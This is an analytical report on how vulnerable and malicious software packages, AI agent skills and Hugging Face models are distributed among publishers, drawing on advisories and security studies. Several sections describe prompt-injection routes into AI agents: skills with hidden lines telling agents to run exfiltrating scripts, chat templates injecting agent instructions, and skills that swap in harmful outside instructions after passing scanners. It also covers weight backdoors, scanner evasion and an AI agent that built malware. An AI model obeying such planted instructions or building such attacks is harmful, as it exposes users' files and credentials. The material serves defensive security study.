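This affects the comparison between the 15 largest publishers and everyone else. Of the 3,523 skills from those 15 publishers, 27.9% were flagged. If the skills were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 26.4% to 29.4%, which just excludes the overall rate of 26.1%. Treating the publishers as the independent units widens the interval to about 22% to 34%, so the data is compatible with large publishers in general being somewhat better or somewhat worse than average.

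In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched security fixes for signs of AI coding agents and found an extreme case of clustering. Their software mistook people named Devin for the AI agent Devin, which caused 29 false matches among 498 security advisories. One person's work on a single repository accounted for 28 of the false matches. To allow for such clusters, the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole repositories instead of individual advisories.

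### Advisories in npm and PyPI

Evidence of vulnerabilities in npm and PyPI usually comes from security advisories, which are public notices that certain versions of a package have a flaw. Many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier that different databases share. Older studies mostly counted advisories by package, not by maintainer.

Zimmermann and colleagues used npm's own advisories up to April 2018. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) summarises reports by the security company Snyk on npm packages up to November 2017. For PyPI, Bagmar and colleagues used a curated list, Safety DB, and *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (2021) cites a study by Alfadel and colleagues.

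| Study | Registry | Reports | Packages affected | Reports per affected package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | npm | 609 | 600 | 1.0 |
| *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* | npm | 399 | 269 | 1.5 |
| Bagmar and colleagues | PyPI | 269 | 132 | 2.0 |
| Alfadel and colleagues | PyPI | 550 | 252 | 2.2 |

The two npm datasets disagree partly because npm's own advisories include packages that imitate the names of popular ones, while the Snyk reports in the survey omit them. Such packages are usually malware rather than flawed code, and no patch can fix them. They accounted for a large part of the unpatched advisories that Zimmermann and colleagues checked by hand.

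In September 2026, GitHub's advisory database, which combines npm and PyPI with other registries, held 35,774 advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed and matched to a package. Segal and colleagues traced 31,226 of these to 7,647 available repositories with 5,019 owners, an average of about six advisories per owner. Most repositories had only one advisory, but openclaw, an open-source AI agent, had 629, and TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, had 421.

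The distribution of vulnerabilities across publishers is clearly heavy-tailed, but it doesn't show whether some publishers have more flaws than expected for the amount of code they publish. TensorFlow and a twenty-line text-formatting package each count as one repository. A fair comparison would need to measure how much code each publisher releases, and probably how complex it is.

Figures for organisations have a similar limitation. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, 987 organisations published 2,903 CVEs through GitHub in 2025. About half of these CVEs were for software outside the registries that GitHub's database covers. The top ten organisations published 377 CVEs, or 13% of the total. LabReDeS published the most, with 130, more than three times as many as the next organisation. It had never published a CVE through GitHub before, so its rank partly reflects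 its decision to start using the service.

### Who gets examined

An advisory exists only if somebody finds a flaw and reports it. A publisher's expected count is therefore

recorded flaws = actual flaws × chance that someone finds and reports each one

If two publishers each have 100 flaws, and researchers find 60 of the first publisher's and 5 of the second's, the first will have twelve times as many advisories. This discovery bias can make the most closely examined code look the least secure.

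Two search campaigns produced 261 of the 609 npm advisories that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, or 43%. One produced 141 advisories, all published in January 2017, about packages that downloaded files over unencrypted connections. The other was a research project that found 120 packages in which an attacker could read files outside the intended folder. These advisories appeared because researchers chose a type of mistake that was easy to search for and looked for it across the registry, not because the packages had suddenly become less secure.

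Later reviews have had similar effects. Go packages account for 11% of GitHub's reviewed advisories overall but 17% of those from 2025, largely because GitHub went back to look for Go advisories it might have missed. That year npm had about 610 reviewed advisories and PyPI about 700, although npm has more than four times as many packages. Many npm packages are tiny, so this doesn't show that Python developers make more mistakes.

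Scanning everything with the same tool avoids much of this bias, but it flags far more packages than advisories do. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) covered almost the whole registry and found at least one possible problem, mostly of low severity, in a little under half of all packages. In the data that Bagmar and colleagues used, only 132 of 206,296 packages, or 0.06%, had a CVE. The scanner certainly raised many false alarms, and the CVE list missed real flaws. SkillScan shares the advantage over advisories because it applied the same rules to every publisher, but it still makes more mistakes on some kinds of skill than others.

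In 2026, AI models that hunt for bugs greatly increased the number of recorded flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge began in April, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in GitHub's database between January and late September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Openclaw's 629 advisories made up only a small part of the increase.

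A publisher's count can therefore rise several times over without any change in the quality of its code. The count also depends on how quickly GitHub works through its backlog. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 in May. GitHub reviewed a record 1,560 advisories that month and still fell behind. It prioritizes severe flaws and influential projects, so publishers of minor packages may appear in the count later.

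### Exploitability, harm and negligence

Counts of flagged skills and advisories are useful for deciding where to look for flawed code, but few of the flaws they record lead to known attacks. Roughly half of recent reviewed advisories are rated high or critical, based on how bad an attack could be. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance of an attack within 30 days, and its median estimate for these advisories is about 0.3%. Of the 4,101 advisories that GitHub reviewed in 2025, 18 matched the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue omits attacks that nobody has noticed, so the true number may be higher.

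There is less evidence about whether flagged skills do any damage. Liu and colleagues report running 25 high-severity skills in isolated containers, choosing ones that SkillScan had flagged with especially high confidence. Eighteen behaved as predicted, for example by reading stored credentials or contacting a suspicious address. Four gave unclear results, and three were legitimate security tools. These were among the most suspicious skills in the dataset, so the 72% confirmation rate can't be applied to the rest. The paper is also inconsistent about this test, since the researchers write in its ethics statement that they did not run any potentially malicious skills.

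*Technical Report* (2026), a survey of skill marketplaces, found no malicious behaviour among the popular skills it checked on skills.sh, but found that up to 9% of them handled passwords carelessly or had other weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

A long list of flaws doesn't prove negligence. In Liu and colleagues' data, skills updated within the previous 90 days were about as likely to be flagged as older ones, so neglect doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between publishers. Advisories may even be a sign of care. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared repositories whose maintainers had published advisories through GitHub's own tools with repositories whose advisories came only from elsewhere. Those that published their own tended to be more actively maintained and were more likely to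 have a written security policy. A publisher who investigates every report and announces every fix may have a longer record than one who ignores reports.

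## Counting malicious uploads by publisher

Malicious skills are much more concentrated among a few publishers than flawed ones are. The 15 largest skill publishers had about the share of flawed skills that their size predicts. In the most careful study, a single publisher made more than half of the malicious skills. In other counts, most malicious skills also came from one or two accounts. However, several of these counts cover the same skills, and the way researchers look for malware can exaggerate the concentration.

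### One publisher with 85 malicious skills

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The study of vulnerable skills discussed above had the same first author and used the same marketplaces, but its scanner couldn't distinguish deliberate harm from careless code. This time the researchers ran the suspicious skills to see what the code did.

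The researchers first searched the skills' scripts and instructions for 14 patterns typical of attacks, such as code that collects passwords. They also used an AI model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for manipulation that a text search would miss. Together, these checks flagged 4,287 skills as possibly malicious, 4.4% of the total.

The researchers then ran every candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. Of these candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside server. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. The marketplaces have since removed or delisted all 157, which supports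 the classification, although the operators knew which skills the researchers had reported.

One publisher, identified only as smp_170, made 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Those 85 skills contained 370 of the 632 labelled vulnerabilities (58.5%). A "vulnerability" is an instance of a harmful technique, so one skill can have several. The 85 skills imitated well-known brands in 15 industries and followed a single template, with 26 identical lines.

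This publisher also dominates the study's other results. Liu, Chen and colleagues classed 110 of the 157 skills (70%) as "data thieves", which typically download and run outside code to steal credentials. If all 85 of smp_170's skills are data thieves, as their shared template suggests, only 25 of the remaining 72 (35%) are. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a typical malicious publisher does.

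### An outlier or the end of a smooth distribution

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that smp_170, which published 85 of the 157 malicious skills, is an outlier and that the other publishers are much smaller. Many heavy-tailed distributions have no such outlier. In one common pattern, the second-largest publisher has half as many items as the largest, and the third has a third as many. Under that pattern, the next two publishers would have about 43 and 28 skills, and the top three together would account for 156 of the 157.

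They support this with a Gini coefficient of 0.454 and a kurtosis of −1.98, but neither figure seems to describe inequality among publishers. Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, and its lowest possible value on this scale, −2, means that the values fall into two equal groups. One very large publisher among many small ones would produce a high positive kurtosis. A Gini coefficient of 0.454 would be possible only if at most 11 publishers had made all 157 skills.

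The figures make more sense if each skill, rather than each publisher, is one observation, scored by the number of malicious skills its publisher made. The 85 skills from smp_170 then score 85 each. If 72 other publishers made one skill each, those skills score 1, the Gini coefficient is 0.449 and the kurtosis is −1.97, both close to the published figures. The smooth pattern of 85, 43, 28 and 1 would give about 0.2 and −1.6. The statistics therefore support describing smp_170 as an outlier, but the published Gini coefficient of 0.454 isn't comparable with those calculated across publishers.

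If each of the other 72 publishers had one malicious skill, the Gini coefficient across publishers would be 0.53. Counting each of the 13,590 repositories in the study as a publisher, including those with no malicious skills, would raise the coefficient above 0.99.

The 54.1% share is also uncertain because the researchers missed some malicious skills. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and judged that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 78 more malicious skills. The publisher's share would then be 36% if it made none of them and 69% if it made them all.

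The researchers attributed another 93.2% of the sample to dormant malware that hadn't activated within 60 seconds. If that were right, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and smp_170's share could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. The estimate is hard to believe because the researchers judged that most of the 605 skills that had behaved suspiciously but failed their review were benign tools. Candidates that did nothing suspicious should be malicious less often than those 605.

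### ClawHavoc

The best-known attack on a skill marketplace took place on ClawHub, which serves users of the agent OpenClaw. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Another company, Koi Security, disclosed the attack the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

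Most of the skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube summarisers. Their documentation often ran to 500 lines or more and included instructions to install a "helper" program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not scan. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which installed a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

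By 5 February Antiy CERT had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, from 12 accounts.

| Account | Malicious packages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu | 677 | 57.2% |
| sakaen736jih | 390 | 32.9% |
| moonshine-100rze | 60 | 5.1% |
| zaycv | 19 | 1.6% |
| aslaep123 | 14 | 1.2% |
| jordanprater | 10 | 0.8% |
| The other six | 14 | 1.2% |

Across these 12 accounts, the HHI is 0.44 and the Gini coefficient is 0.81. The top account's share is similar to smp_170's, but here the second account's share is also very large. If the same actor ran both accounts, that actor uploaded 90% of the packages. Antiy CERT did not settle how the uploaders were connected.

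### Why the totals differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub from early 2026 range from a few dozen to more than a thousand. According to SC Media, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Snyk (2026), a developer security company, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, and human review confirmed that 76 were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, identified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious.

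| Count | What the researchers examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Every skill available at the time of its audit | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's upload history to 5 February, including removed skills | 1,184 |
| Snyk | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh as of 5 February | 76 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 publicly available skills | 49 |

Much of the gap between 341 and 1,184 probably comes from timing. Koi Security counted the skills available at one moment, while Antiy CERT included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Uploads also continued after Koi's disclosure. The account hightower6eu had uploaded 354 malicious skills on 31 January and a total of 677 by 5 February. Both companies counted every malicious skill they found, but only Koi Security tied nearly all of its total to one campaign. Antiy CERT's evidence does not show that all 1,184 packages belong to a single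 campaign.

Snyk's count of 76 is low because it covers only skills that its staff confirmed by hand, and because ClawHub had already removed many malicious skills by the date of the scan. Snyk's automated scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills and some kind of security flaw in 1,467. The headline of Snyk's report describes all 1,467 as "malicious payloads", although they include honest mistakes such as passwords left in the text.

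Snyk counted each combination of author and skill name once, however many versions existed, so an attacker who republished the same skill under 20 names was counted as having 20 skills. This rule suits estimates of exposure, because each name may attract different users, but it inflates the counts of publishers who upload copies. If near-identical skills counted once, smp_170's 85 would count as one, and its share of the malicious skills in that study would fall from 54.1% to 1.4%.

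None of the ClawHub lists is complete. Snyk attributed more than 40 skills to zaycv, while Antiy CERT attributed 19. Snyk also named an account, pepe276, that is missing from Antiy CERT's table. Bitdefender, as cited by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. The share works out to 12% from Koi Security's figures and about 2% from those of Snyk and *ClawdPwned*.

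These counts include many of the same skills, so they don't independently confirm the same pattern. Antiy CERT, Snyk and *ClawdPwned* all name zaycv and aslaep123, and Antiy CERT and Snyk both list aslaep123's skills `base-agent` and `bybit-agent`. The security company Acronis attributed more than 575 malicious skills to 13 accounts. That pattern is so similar to Antiy CERT's that both may largely describe the same uploads.

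The skills from smp_170 are better evidence of a second case, because Liu, Chen and colleagues collected them from other marketplaces in January, and the mass uploads to ClawHub began only on the last day of that month. The skill counts are therefore perhaps two separate examples of extreme concentration, not five or six.

### How searches can exaggerate concentration

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of malicious skills for testing detection tools. It includes 703 real malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, and 569 of them (81%) came from just two accounts. The other 48 accounts average fewer than three each. Of the 703 skills, 607 contain instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, the method used in ClawHavoc.

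The researchers started with accounts and skills named in public reports. They then searched ClawHub and its mirrors for other skills by the same accounts or with related tags or topics, and recovered deleted skills from the code repositories' history. Two reviewers checked that every skill was malicious. This is a sensible way to collect test cases, but it favours large publishers. Some of the skills also appear in earlier lists. For example, `moltbookagent` and `publish-dist`, which Guo and colleagues analyse in detail, are on Snyk's list under pepe276.

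Suppose one account has 300 malicious skills and 300 other accounts have one each, so the large account has half of the total. If each skill has a 2% chance of appearing in a public report, the large account is almost certain to appear at least once, and researchers can then collect all 300 of its skills. Only about six of the single-skill accounts will appear. The large account will therefore make up about 98% of the collection.

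Copies also help investigators find the rest of a batch, because once they know the 26 identical lines in smp_170's skills, they can search a whole marketplace for them. They can't find a one-off attack this way. For example, one malicious skill in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues was a copy of a legitimate tool for PowerPoint files, with three lines added to a file of more than 480. Those lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which sent the user's files to an outside server.

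The choice of scanner can matter as much as the search method. Guo and colleagues tested several tools on their 703 real skills. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, detected 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, the dominant type in the collection, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. Sentry's skill scanner, which uses an AI model and fixed rules, detected 97.0% of the first group and 81.8% of the second.

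If one actor uploaded 100 skills of the first type and 100 other people each uploaded one of the second, VirusTotal would detect about 99 of the actor's skills and nine of the others. The actor would then appear to have uploaded 92% of the malicious skills instead of 50%. With Sentry's scanner, the actor's apparent share would be 54%. These detection rates are rough because the collection contains only 33 credential-stealing skills. Sentry's scanner also wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 benign skills, so its findings need human review before they are used to count malware.

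Some attacks may be undetectable at the time a scanner checks for them. Li and colleagues describe a test by the company Air Security, whose researchers published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to consult an outside web page. Every scanner they tried cleared the skill, and after it passed review, they changed the page. The same company found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on at least one outside source of instructions that might change. Most of these skills are probably harmless, but a count based on the contents of skill folders would miss any whose outside instructions later became harmful.

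Large publishers of malicious packages exist despite these biases, since 677 such packages appeared under one name. It is unclear how many small publishers the searches missed, so the large ones could produce 90% of all malicious skills or a much smaller share.

### One actor behind many accounts

Counting by account can also understate concentration, because some attackers spread their packages across so many accounts that none stands out in a ranking. In 2022 the security company Checkmarx described an actor it called RED-LILI, which automated the creation of npm accounts and published about 800 malicious packages, mostly with a separate account for each. Later that year Checkmarx reported CuteBoi, a cryptocurrency-mining campaign on npm with more than 1,200 packages from more than 1,000 accounts.

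Researchers group accounts into campaigns by shared code, shared servers and similar registration patterns. None of these proves that one person is responsible. Liu, Chen and colleagues linked skills from three publishers because the skills used the same packages and infrastructure, but the publishers may have either worked together or copied from a common source.

Shared code is particularly weak evidence that two uploads came from the same person. Guo and colleagues compared a malicious PyPI package, `pyconau-funtimes`, with a malicious skill called `math-calculator`. The code that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer was nearly identical in both, apart from the server address. Attackers can copy each other's published malware as easily as developers copy useful code, so grouping uploads by code may combine unrelated people.

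On ClawHub, the largest actor's share of the packages in Antiy CERT's table could be anywhere from 57%, if the 12 accounts belong to 12 actors, to 100%, if they all belong to one. Koi Security tied 98% of the malicious skills it found to one campaign, which suggests a share nearer the higher figure, but a campaign may have several participants.

Mass uploads on npm also make it harder to decide what counts as malicious. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers linked more than 150,000 npm packages to a scheme for collecting tea tokens, a cryptocurrency meant to reward open-source developers. The packages filled the registry with junk but didn't steal data from the people who installed them. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2021) identified 339 malware packages across npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry.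 If a count of malicious packages included the token scheme, those packages would make up most of the total, and the measured concentration would mostly reflect spam.

### Uploads and victims

An account's share of malicious uploads may be very different from its share of the harm. Antiy CERT found that 60 packages from moonshine-100rze were still available on 5 February and had been downloaded 14,285 times, an average of 238 each. This account uploaded only 5% of the packages in Antiy CERT's table. Its packages may have been downloaded unusually often because they stayed up longer than most, so multiplying 238 by the attack's 1,184 packages would not give a reliable total.

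A later attack reached far more users with far fewer uploads. Researchers at Zenity Labs uncovered a campaign on skills.sh that imitated real skills and stole developers' access keys and passwords. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, about 119 times the downloads of moonshine-100rze's 60 packages. Li and colleagues date the campaign to July 2026 and mention seven locations with the same installation instructions. Whoever was responsible would rank far below hightower6eu by number of uploads.

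The 1.7 million is a total of downloads, not of different people, as Zenity stressed according to The Next Web, so it is not a count of victims either. Some people may have installed only a clean version, because the attackers kept the skills harmless while they gained users and added the malicious instructions later. Attackers can also inflate download figures. Li and colleagues report that the ClawHavoc attackers did this to make their skills rank higher.

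Liu, Chen and colleagues cite *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), which covered 4,669 malicious packages and found that about 75% had reached end users' projects. This percentage doesn't measure how widely each package spread, because a package with one installation counts as much as one with a million.

Removing an item stops new downloads from that page but does not delete copies already downloaded. Even after discovery, more than 72% of the malicious PyPI packages in the 2023 study remained on mirror servers, which hold copies of the registry. In the July 2026 campaign, the hosting platforms removed the malicious skills within 12 hours of notification, but copies remained on the computers of people who had installed them and in other collections that had reproduced them. The skill format has no way to recall those copies.

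## Evidence from model hubs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) reports that ten publishers received 53% of the downloads of Hugging Face models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Researchers know much less about who uploads malicious models, because large scans mostly count models rather than the accounts that upload them. The best information about those accounts comes from reports on individual attacks.

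### How a downloaded model can cause harm

Pickle files can run code when a program opens them, but attackers can also include Python scripts in a model's repository. The model's configuration file can point to these scripts. If the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the software runs them before it reads the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk on several hubs, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

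SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) described a flaw in Hugging Face's main software library that let a model's configuration file run code even when remote code was turned off. Nearly two months later, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in another of the company's libraries.

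Chat models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text given to the model. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) found templates that secretly added instructions to this text. Some told AI agents to download and run a script. Others made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command unpacked a Windows program that the attacker had added to the end of the model file, after the weights. The software that runs the model does not read that part of the file.

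A model's weights can contain hidden, unwanted behaviour even if its repository contains no malicious code. For example, someone could train a coding model to write insecure programs only when the request mentions a particular company. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses "backdoor" for a related threat, a hidden change to a model's architecture that produces manipulated answers to certain inputs. Neither attack would necessarily do anything suspicious to the user's computer.

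The simplest attack is to ask the user to run the malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release with instructions to run `loader.py`. On Windows, the program installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### What safer formats and scanning change

Loading a safetensors file doesn't run code. The loader also rejects files with extra data at the end, so an attacker couldn't hide a program there as in Düzgün's example. But the format doesn't make scripts and chat templates safe, because they are in separate files. Pickle files have become less dangerous too. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), PyTorch 2.6 and later block the malicious pickle files from one recent attack by default.

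The move to safetensors also created a risk. An automated account, the Safetensors bot, proposes converted files for models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* explains how an attacker could have abused the bot to send changes to any model whose owners trusted it and replace users' models. Ranking publishers by downloads would not show how many models the bot could affect.

In 2025 Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Most model scanners check files against a list of dangerous functions. Attackers can evade them by using unlisted functions that do the same thing, or by packaging the file so that the scanner can't read it. A heise online news report, *Hugging Face*, describes two malicious models compressed in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP. One of the hub's scanners apparently didn't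 recognise them as pickle files.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested models by running them and recording their requests to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. PickleScan, which the hub uses, detected 56% of them, and ModelScan, another scanner, detected 29%. The median test took 12.3 seconds, so a hub could plausibly test every upload this way. However, the method misses malware that doesn't activate during the test, and it isn't designed to detect models sabotaged to give bad answers.

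### Concentration of downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's own download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Most of the comparisons include only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated systems keep downloading old models that nobody uses. For instance, a popular program for running models downloads an old one, OPT-125M, in its routine tests. The age limit gives a better picture of current popularity, but it leaves out older models that companies still rely on. An attacker who took over the account of a publisher of such a model could do a lot of damage.

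Among models created in the year to August 2025, the publisher lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, DeepSeek had 9.6%, comfy had 5.4% and Qwen had 4.6%. No publisher outside the top ten had more than 2.2%, so the HHI must be between 0.046 and 0.057. The top ten publishers had 53.4% of downloads, while the ten most downloaded models had only 13.2%, so a hub would cover far more downloads by monitoring ten publishers than by monitoring ten models.

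Three of the top ten (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) mainly repackage other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. Together they had 24.4% of downloads. If someone downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a DeepSeek model, an analyst could credit the download to either publisher. The shares above credit the uploader, which is right for estimating the effect of an account takeover, because the uploader's account controls the file. Crediting DeepSeek would be better for estimating how many people a flaw in the original weights might affect.

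Concentration fell sharply before it rose again. In the years before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. The paper gives 2021 HHIs of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two figures must have been swapped, since grouping developers by country can only raise the HHI.

After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, hobbyists and online communities published thousands of variants. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to over 50%. Longpre and colleagues credited these downloads to the original developers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 53.4% above. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen. The data ends that August, so it can't show whether the rise continued into 2026. The hub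 has since changed hands, as Stokel-Walker mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia now owns it.

### Base models and their derivatives

Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of others. Some are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data, and others are quantized, meaning their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. The model that a copy was made from is called its base model, or parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models into family trees that link each parent to its children. Researchers can count a model's descendants much as they count a package's dependents.

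Older estimates of how many models share a base are rough. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) names BERT, a language model from Google, as the most common architecture, but gives the number of models that depend on it as 10,247 in one place and 1,673 in another. Two models can also share an architecture without sharing any weights.

Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. Only 136 had any fine-tuned children, and four of those parents accounted for 206 of the 419 children (49%). YOLO11, an image-recognition model from Ultralytics, had the most, with 100. Some children are probably missing from the count because the researchers relied on model authors to name the parent model.

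On npm, one bad release can spread quickly to existing packages that depend on it, but a fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights and does not update when the base model changes. An attacker who takes over the base model publisher's account can therefore reach only people who download the base model afterwards and users of any new derivatives they make from it. For the same reason, a security fix to the base model doesn't reach existing derivatives. Adapters are an exception, because they contain only a set of changes and need the base model to run. If the software running an adapter downloads the base model's latest version, the adapter's users are exposed much as a package's users are.

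Whether a derivative model inherits a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Hidden behaviour in the weights may survive fine-tuning, and a malicious chat template survives if the new author copies it. Malware in a pickle file could attack the person doing the fine-tuning, but saving the new model normally creates a new file without the malware. Derivatives often keep the unsafe format, however. Nguyen and colleagues followed `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a flagged sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, and found that only four of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives had switched to safetensors.

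Inheritance seems to explain few of the flags. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Counting the flagged children of flagged parents gives 43, although the two numbers should be equal. Both may be too low, because scanners had not checked most of the classifier's children, and the same may be true of other families.

### Flagged models and confirmed attacks

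Estimates of how many models are malicious vary with the method. *Models Are Codes* (2024) analysed the code in more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, along with nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) loaded 77,974 model files and watched for behaviour that normal models don't show. It flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand.

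| Source | What it covers on Hugging Face | Result | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Protect AI's database, which covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 | 16,977 flagged by January 2026 | About 1,200 |
| *Models Are Codes* | Over 705,000 models | 91 malicious | 13 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 malicious | 29 |
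| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded from March to May 2026 | 41 malicious | 39 |
| Düzgün | All 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 | 5 malicious | 0.15 |

The increase from 13 to 39 doesn't show that malicious models have become more common. The 77,974 files were all PyTorch and Keras models, many in formats that can run code. Ali and Case examined recent uploads, which Hugging Face had less time to remove. Düzgün's rate is very low because the scan looked only for malicious chat templates and hidden data, not for pickle files or scripts.

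Many flagged models were not designed to cause harm. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a test model from Hugging Face itself. Stokel-Walker describes another group, more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safety restrictions removed. These models might help someone plan an attack, but that doesn't make them dangerous to download.

Even a model that behaves maliciously may not be part of an attack. The study that tested the 77,974 files also examined a standard research collection of 84 supposedly malicious models. Eighteen did little more than print a message, and another did nothing harmful. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. Researchers also upload malicious models to test the hub's scanners. *On the (In)Security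 of Loading Machine Learning Models* did this with Hugging Face's permission. A ranking of uploaders could therefore put a security researcher near the top.

### Malicious models by uploader

No published study seems to examine how confirmed malicious models across a whole hub are divided among uploaders. The 41 models that Ali and Case found might all belong to one account, or each to a different one. Reports on individual campaigns do name accounts.

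In the largest of these campaigns, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that most of the attack's downloads came from a single repository. It was presented as a small test version of Qwen2 but contained only a script that secretly mined cryptocurrency.

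| Campaign in 2026 | Repositories | Accounts | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI release, April and May | 7 | 2 | About 244,000 for one repository, almost certainly inflated |
| Fake Qwen2 models, from September | 31 | 7 | Over 32,000, of which one repository had 28,412 |
| Mir2k, November | 2 with malware | 1 | 1,946 |
| timdedid, November | 3 | 1 | 482 |
| Models built by an AI agent, November | 13 | 1 | No known victims |

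None of these accounts comes close to the 677 malicious packages that one account uploaded to ClawHub. But repository counts can be misleading even for small campaigns. Among the AI agent's 13 repositories, which the security company JFrog investigated, ThreatRoundup lists two fake models, nine tests and two places to store stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release. Including them would raise Mir2k's total from 2 to 14.

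Publishers rank differently by downloads than by uploads. The five malicious models Düzgün describes came from Mir2k and timdedid. Mir2k uploaded fewer of them than timdedid but had 80% of the downloads. Some of Mir2k's downloads came before 26 November, when the attacker changed the chat templates to make the models display the harmful command. Those earlier downloads included the hidden malware but not the instructions to run it.

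Attackers can also buy or fake popularity. The fake OpenAI release became the top trending repository on Hugging Face and gained 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of those likes came from accounts whose names fit two auto-generated patterns. Some of these accounts also followed a second publisher, `anthfu`, which had six repositories with nearly identical malware. One actor probably controlled all seven repositories, although two accounts published them.

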